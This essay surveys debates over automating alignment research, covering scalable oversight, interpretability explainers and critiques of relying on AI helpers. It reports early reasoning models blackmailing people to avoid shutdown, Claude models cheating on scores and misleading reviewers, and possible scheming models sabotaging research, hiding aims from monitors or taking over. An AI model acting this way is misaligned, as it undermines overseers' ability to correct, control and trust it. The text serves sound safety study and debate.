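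A developer who trains an agent on easier tasks will have trouble finding out whether the training worked. The developer can measure how well the agent predicts the results of honesty tests, but must be able to recognise a good test to measure whether the agent also designs good ones. And if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still learn little about honesty.

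Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could get better at judging the difficult tasks themselves, or they could understand how training carries over between tasks well enough to predict it. They can't yet make such predictions, but Carlsmith is hopeful that experiments on how training carries over could achieve a lot even without a detailed view of what happens inside the model, as long as the model isn't deliberately misleading its developers.

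### Debate and other kinds of scalable oversight

Most kinds of scalable oversight split a difficult judgement into easier parts. In debate, a method from 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge. Each tries to find the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge may only have to settle that point instead of checking the whole argument. A related method, recursive reward modelling, uses AI assistants to help people evaluate another AI's work, and people can train those assistants in the same way.

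Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such help can go. He finds it hard to imagine it helping ordinary online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. People judging research on superintelligence might face a similar gap in understanding.

Splitting a question into parts also doesn't remove the need for judgement. For example, someone assessing whether a new model is scheming might have to decide how relevant it is that an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model had a certain result. Experts could disagree about that even after hearing both sides. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

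Combining the parts is harder still. Debate works best for a chain of deductions, where one false step refutes the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. In the example with ten tests, a judge could correctly find nothing wrong with any of the papers and still accept a risk of 0.002% when the true figure was 17%. A debater could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it was to be false, and existing methods offer no good way to do this.

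Practical results have been modest as well. Leike reports that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. If so, the lack of progress may reflect the available test tasks more than the techniques.

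Some proposals address how to combine evidence. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on one another and how strongly. This makes the known links explicit but can't include those that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could read properly. A separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much information the studies had kept. If the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, though, a faithful condensation would probably contain it too.

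Researchers can at least test these remedies on problems whose answers somebody knows. They can ask non-experts to judge work in a field where experts know the correct verdict, and see which kind of AI assistance brings the non-experts closest to it. They can give agents a research problem that people solved after the agents' training data ends. They can also have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. A method that failed such tests would be a poor choice for judging alignment research. Passing would show only that a method can help people judge work that other people already understand, which is easier than judging work that nobody understands.

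## Why a misaligned superintelligence may remain unsolved

Even if automated researchers do well on every problem people know how to measure, their developer might still not know how to align a superintelligence. Alignment methods have so far worked on models that people can understand. A model capable enough to help may be unsafe until someone aligns it. If it is scheming, it could undermine the research and mislead people about what goes on inside other models. Even honest, human-level research may not find an answer before someone makes an irreversible mistake.

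Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known critics of automating alignment research. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the idea in Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* lists whether people can "just direct AI to solve the problem for us" as one of the chapter's questions.

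### People can still read today's models

Leike accepts much of this objection. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. They depend on that understanding when they write training data, study transcripts and check whether a model has improved. Once they can't follow a model's actions, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

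Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports similar views. Hubinger told Transformer that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than humans, and that nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with it. Greenblatt said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. In his own essay, Hubinger adds that overseeing a system less intelligent than humans shouldn't be very hard. If so, people should expect success with current models whether or not the harder problem has a solution, so that success is little evidence either way.

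The 2026 experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* deliberately left out scalable oversight and getting a model to reveal what it knows, two tasks the paper considers hard to supervise. They targeted failures with public benchmarks instead, partly because automating research is safer when a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines what works. That was sensible for an early study, but these two tasks are among those that would matter most with a model nobody can interpret.

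The progress on ordinary models has still been impressive. Leike recalls that most of the early reasoning models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made new training data to address this, and the rate of blackmail in its tests has stayed close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* offers an analogy for why this might not be reassuring. In the analogy, NASA wants to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. Its wooden rockets burn up, but it reports good progress because it has moved from maple to oak.

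The analogy works only if aligning a superintelligence needs something as different from current methods as metal is from wood, and nobody knows whether it does. OpenAI raised the possibility in 2022, warning that most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful after a major discontinuity or paradigm shift. It also warned that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to giving AI a good training signal, which was the focus of most of its plan.

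Leike's answer is that people only need a trustworthy researcher of human ability, which can then work on the rest. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, takes this further. When a commenter asked how people would oversee an AI's alignment research, the author asked in return how people would train superintelligences to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. A slightly weaker superintelligence would do that training instead of people. It would need to be aligned, which depends on the model before it, and so on back to one that people could still check.

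For this to work, each model has to be able to grade a better one. In the reply's example, an agent that can do research tasks that take a human expert 12 months has to train a successor for 24-month tasks. Many copies of the 12-month agent could share the grading, or the agent could be given answers that the successor can't see. For example, it could collect hard forecasting questions from the past and grade the successor's forecasts against what happened.

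Both methods are useful but limited. Shared grading assumes that a long piece of research divides into parts that can be judged separately. Carlsmith expects that judging a paper one paragraph at a time would be hard, and he cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person. Historical questions have known answers, but nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so the historical record has no example of it. A successor trained on such questions might become an excellent forecaster without becoming any more honest about its own plans.

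### Aligning the helper first

The last limitation OpenAI listed in 2022 was that a model able to speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than a general human-level AI. In that case, even the least capable useful model could be too dangerous to use, and OpenAI accepted that it would then get little help from its own systems.

It argued that this was unlikely to be a problem because the work needs only "narrower" systems, which would probably be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Language models seemed especially suitable because they had learned a lot about human values from the internet and, without further training, were not agents pursuing goals of their own.

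Some of this is now out of date. The automated researchers of 2026 were general-purpose Claude models that Anthropic had trained to act as agents, and in the August study they could search the web. Alignment is also not a very narrow subject. Carlsmith grants that it may require an AI to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help an AI trying to escape control. He thinks the added risk is worth taking because these topics are already in models' training text.

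OpenAI's warning hasn't come true so far, because the least capable models that can help with alignment research have been safe enough to use. Claude models found useful alignment methods in 2026, and Anthropic's monitors caught them cheating on scores and misleading reviewers, which is bad but not catastrophic. The dispute is now about whether models capable of solving alignment would also be safe enough to use.

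Yudkowsky and Soares think there is no level of ability at which an AI could safely solve alignment for us. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes a passage from their book saying that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if it were honest, would say so. They argue that an AI able to solve it would have to exceed "humanity's geniuses", and that people can't trust such an AI before they have solved alignment. According to *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, they do think AI can probably do part of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that this would be good.

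The reply to their argument is that a research helper has a much lower standard to meet than a ruler of the world. Its author describes a "god emperor test", which a model passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even if it could do anything it liked. He says most people would fail. A helper only has to follow instructions on research tasks much like the ones it trained on. A thousand such helpers might together be more capable than any genius, but each would still be doing a familiar kind of work, and he sees no reason why running more copies would make them want to take over.

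Several commenters thought this assumed what it had to prove. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour, so a model that is reliable over a year of work would already be a large part of the solution. Another copy of Claude can check code for cheating, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI would make it follow instructions better or help it avoid oversight.

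They also disagreed about how confident anyone should be. The author thought a model trained on year-long tasks might learn either to scheme or to follow instructions. The commenter compared this to guessing the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. The last digit must be 0 because 10 is one of those numbers, but someone who hadn't noticed this might think every digit was equally likely. The comparison is a fair warning against treating ignorance as even odds, but it helps the pessimists only if they can point to a similarly decisive fact about training. The candidate in that discussion was that training an AI to pursue goals effectively also pushes it to resist correction, which is plausible but far less certain than the arithmetic.

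*Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us* includes a stricter view, that AI can do alignment work only if people could already do it without AI. Carlsmith disagrees because he thinks people might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they can't align a superintelligence directly. He also notes that nobody complains about AI doing people's "capabilities homework". He suspects that most critics don't object to AI help in itself, but think human researchers must make much more progress than the plan's supporters expect before that help can be trusted. If the critics are right, more human effort should go into aligning the first AI helper, a conclusion supporters could accept without giving up the plan.

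### Helpers with their own aims

A scheming model could spoil its alignment research or withhold the best of it, and people might not find out in time.

Alignment research done by an AI that may be misaligned needs stricter review than research normally gets. Carlsmith compares this review to checking an employee's work. An employer usually looks for honest mistakes, and perhaps for attempts to get an undeserved good rating. An employee who secretly wants the company to fail is harder to catch, because they may design the damage to appear long after the review. Physics and biology have a good record of correcting errors, but they have rarely faced much deliberate sabotage.

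He replies that developers can combine several defences. They can hope for models that don't scheme, and give suspect models only work that people can check thoroughly. They may also be able to detect scheming and train it away.

Tools that look inside a model are supposed to help with misalignment, but if another model writes the explanations, the explanations are only as trustworthy as that model. In 2022, OpenAI listed the risk that AI assistance would amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant as a limitation of its alignment approach. It also admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness, a model's ability to behave well in unusual conditions. A year later, its researchers hoped to use smaller, trusted models as explainers, although more capable explainers scored higher in their own results.

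A calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer might weigh ability against trust. Before the check, the developer thinks it equally likely that a new model is misaligned and that it isn't. An explainer then examines the model's internals and reports no problem. It never raises a false alarm. If the model is misaligned, the explainer conceals this with probability *c*, and otherwise finds it with probability *d*. The chance that a misaligned model gets through is

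*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

and, after a clean report, the risk that the model is misaligned is *m*/(1 + *m*).

| Explainer | *d* | *c* | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and trusted | 80% | 0% | 17% |
| Strong and honest | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong, with some doubt about its honesty | 95% | 10% | 13% |
| Strong, with serious doubt | 95% | 30% | 25% |
| The small one and the seriously doubted one together | – | – | 6% |

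The small explainer is the better choice once the chance that the strong one conceals a problem exceeds about 16%. Using both is better still, because a misaligned model then has to escape detection by both. The last row assumes that they fail independently. This is optimistic because a well-hidden problem would be harder for both to find. The small explainer's 80% success rate is also likely to fall as the models it explains become more capable, so OpenAI's idea may work for a few generations of models and then stop being useful.

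### What an explanation would have to show

A high explanation score isn't evidence against hidden misalignment unless the explained neuron or feature relates to the model's aims. Even if half the model were explained perfectly, the other half could still contain a hidden plan.

A more useful test is to have one team secretly train misaligned models and see how often another team finds the problem by examining the models' internals. If a check found misalignment only 21% of the time, the rate at which activation oracles named a secret word, a clean report would lower the risk in the example above from 50% to only about 44%. Lowering it to 1% would require a detection rate of 99%.

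Methods that succeed on planted problems might still fail on misalignment that arises by itself, which may look different inside the model. Researchers would therefore want to test whether explanations predict behaviour in new situations, and whether changing the part of the model that supposedly holds an aim changes the model's behaviour to match. The explanations would also have to keep working on a model that was trying to defeat them. Carlsmith mentions the worry that a superintelligence might manipulate its own internals to mislead interpretability tools.

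Anthropic has one encouraging but more limited result on whether models behave well in audits only because they recognise a test. *Alignment is not solved* reports that researchers used measurements inside Claude models to estimate how much this recognition affected audit results. While working on Claude Opus 4.5, they found and removed a dataset that was causing a lot of the recognition. The final model was much less aware of tests and also much less misaligned. If the earlier good behaviour had mostly been an act, reducing test recognition should have made the behaviour worse.

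This is evidence against one kind of hidden misalignment in one model. Leike's best guess is that test awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement, and he says he can't speak for models from other companies. The result also doesn't rule out a model that hides its aims even when it doesn't suspect a test.

Opinions differ on whether AI systems will become easier or harder to interpret. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* argues that people can game current measures of explanation quality, and that one language model may be unable to fully interpret another of similar ability, just as nobody fully understands another person's thoughts. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests instead that AI systems might find each other easier to interpret than people do because they may "think" in the same language. The evidence that models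 have some special access to their own workings slightly supports this, but it also makes it more urgent to know whether they can be trusted.

According to the same critique, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing an AI is plotting a takeover doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. Carlsmith agrees that this is a serious difficulty but denies that researchers can only make blind adjustments until the warning goes away. The work on Opus 4.5 is a small example in his favour, since the researchers found a cause and removed it. Nobody knows whether the causes of scheming in a far more capable model would be as easy to trace, but even if researchers couldn't fix the scheming, detecting it would give the developer a reason not to deploy the model.

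### Whether human-level research is enough

Automated researchers could all be honest and still fail because the problem is too hard. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to an excavation. A large enough workforce could clear the site if it were sand all the way down, but the author expects bedrock under the sand. In that case, AI labour could make a lot of progress on interpretability but get stuck on deeper questions about agency, such as how to guarantee that an AI will accept correction.

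*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* traces the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence to how people build AI. Early researchers tried to work out a theory of cognition and failed. Their successors mostly train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which produces capable systems without anyone understanding how minds work. The paper describes interpretability research as only a foundation for a future science, though an important one.

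Supporters reply that automation would bring more labour to the problem than anyone has applied before. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed. In three months they would do about 25,000 researcher-years of work, probably far more than the whole field has ever done.

But those three months contain only two and a half years of sequential thinking. If each major idea has to build on the one before, and reaching the answer takes 20 years of such steps, the copies would need two years, however many there were. The reply concedes in a footnote that this may matter, and suggests that the copies could at least help arrange a short pause, in which a year of automated research might be worth more than ten ordinary years.

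Human researchers also don't seem to be converging. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people have been unable for ten years to decide between his views and Christiano's, although both are honest humans. Carlsmith takes seriously the implication that, if disagreement would persist even after vastly more research, some decision-makers could stay wrong about alignment however much human-level work they had to draw on.

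His main reply is that important theories usually make predictions. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, and experiments could test it. He asks how much of what engineers needed for rockets and nuclear reactors was theory that nobody could test by experiment or check by formal methods. He adds that people may not need to understand a superintelligence deeply, as long as the AI systems that build it do. This is reasonable, but engineers could learn from rockets that exploded, and the comparison is weaker if the important failures only happen once.

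Christiano now sounds less confident than the simplest versions of the plan would suggest. In *Paul Christiano*, the notes to a podcast interview, Patel (2026) summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that the AIs will work out the answer while they are rapidly improving one another. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

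If alignment is that hard, AI systems might notice this too and refuse to build successors that could have different goals. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) likes this argument but doesn't trust it. Human values may be unusually "narrow", like the range of temperatures in which people are comfortable, so a future missing one thing people care about could be terrible. If an AI's values are broader, it could accept a successor whose values match its own poorly. AI systems might then easily align successors with themselves while alignment with people stayed unsolved.

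### The first test that counts

Researchers can't safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see whether it does. MIRI argues that an AI that doesn't ultimately care about human welfare would probably want to disempower people, and that it would hide its misalignment until it was almost certain to win. If that is right, the AI would appear aligned in every test before then.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay contrasted alignment with capability research, where people can recover from a failure and try again. Capability research also has clearer measures of success. Together, both differences may make alignment harder to automate, no matter how hard people work on it. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible and was part of why he thinks developers may need to hold back.

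But he doesn't accept that a missing experiment makes prediction impossible. Before handing a friend a kitchen knife, people are often confident that the friend won't attack them with it. He thinks critics have to explain why having the power to take over would change an AI's behaviour. One possible explanation is that the AI was hiding its intentions, which is why the previous examples put so much weight on looking inside models. The friend is also a less worrying case because people have experience with many other people but none with a superintelligence.

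An AI might also behave well only until it has a choice that never came up in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped people to have offspring but did not stop them from inventing birth control. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* responds that most people still want children, often their own biological ones, so the original aim has survived a huge change in circumstances fairly well. Both sides can use this example, because an aim that survives only fairly well may not be enough to make a superintelligence safe to depend on.

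The chance of solving alignment also depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticises the book for skipping the period when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to align the next models, and he considers a sudden leap in intelligence unlikely. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* quotes his criticism and replies that even his slow version takes only months to years. In a discussion of *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, one pessimist agrees that research on controlling untrusted AI systems is important and has a better chance if progress is gradual, but still worries that the whole process will be too fast and sloppy.

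Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence may not have the option of taking over as soon as it exists. It should be easier to contain if people only scan its internals than if they put it to work. They could then study the actual system instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. But the developer would have to leave an extremely valuable new system idle, probably while competitors caught up.

### Pauses, enhanced researchers and never building it

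Carlsmith looks at what people could do without automated alignment research. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or superintelligence might be a long way off, but nobody can choose either. The options people might be able to choose all require some restraint.

| Option | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A long global pause | Time for ordinary researchers to work | Countries and companies have to keep to it for a long time |
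| Biologically enhanced researchers, for example with brain–computer interfaces | Better research by people who probably keep human values | Slow to develop, and the researchers still work at biological speed |
| Digital copies of human brains | Human-like researchers that are fast and easy to copy | The technology doesn't exist, so AI would have to help develop it quickly |
| Never building superintelligence | No need to align it | The pause has to last indefinitely |

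If even an alignment MVP couldn't solve the problem, someone would have to explain why enhanced people could. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these options, and finds none of them more comforting than automating alignment research. After writing the essay, he joined Anthropic, as he mentions in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

When to pause depends partly on security. Christiano told Patel that if a developer delayed releasing a very powerful AI for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or the methods behind it. The developer could then be unable to slow down even if it saw its models going wrong, because others would carry on. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer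 to 10% than to 1%.

Anthropic has described the approaching danger while increasing its use of AI. In June 2026, it wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an AI able to build its own successor doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready. It warned that such a system might increase the risk of people losing control. In August, Anthropic called for more automation but admitted that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

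Even if automated researchers can't align a superintelligence, they could strengthen the case for restraint by producing the evidence of danger that Carlsmith hopes for. Danger should be easier to demonstrate than safety. One model that reliably deceives its developers, in an experiment other teams can repeat, would prove that a training method can fail, but ruling out failure would take more than any number of well-behaved models.
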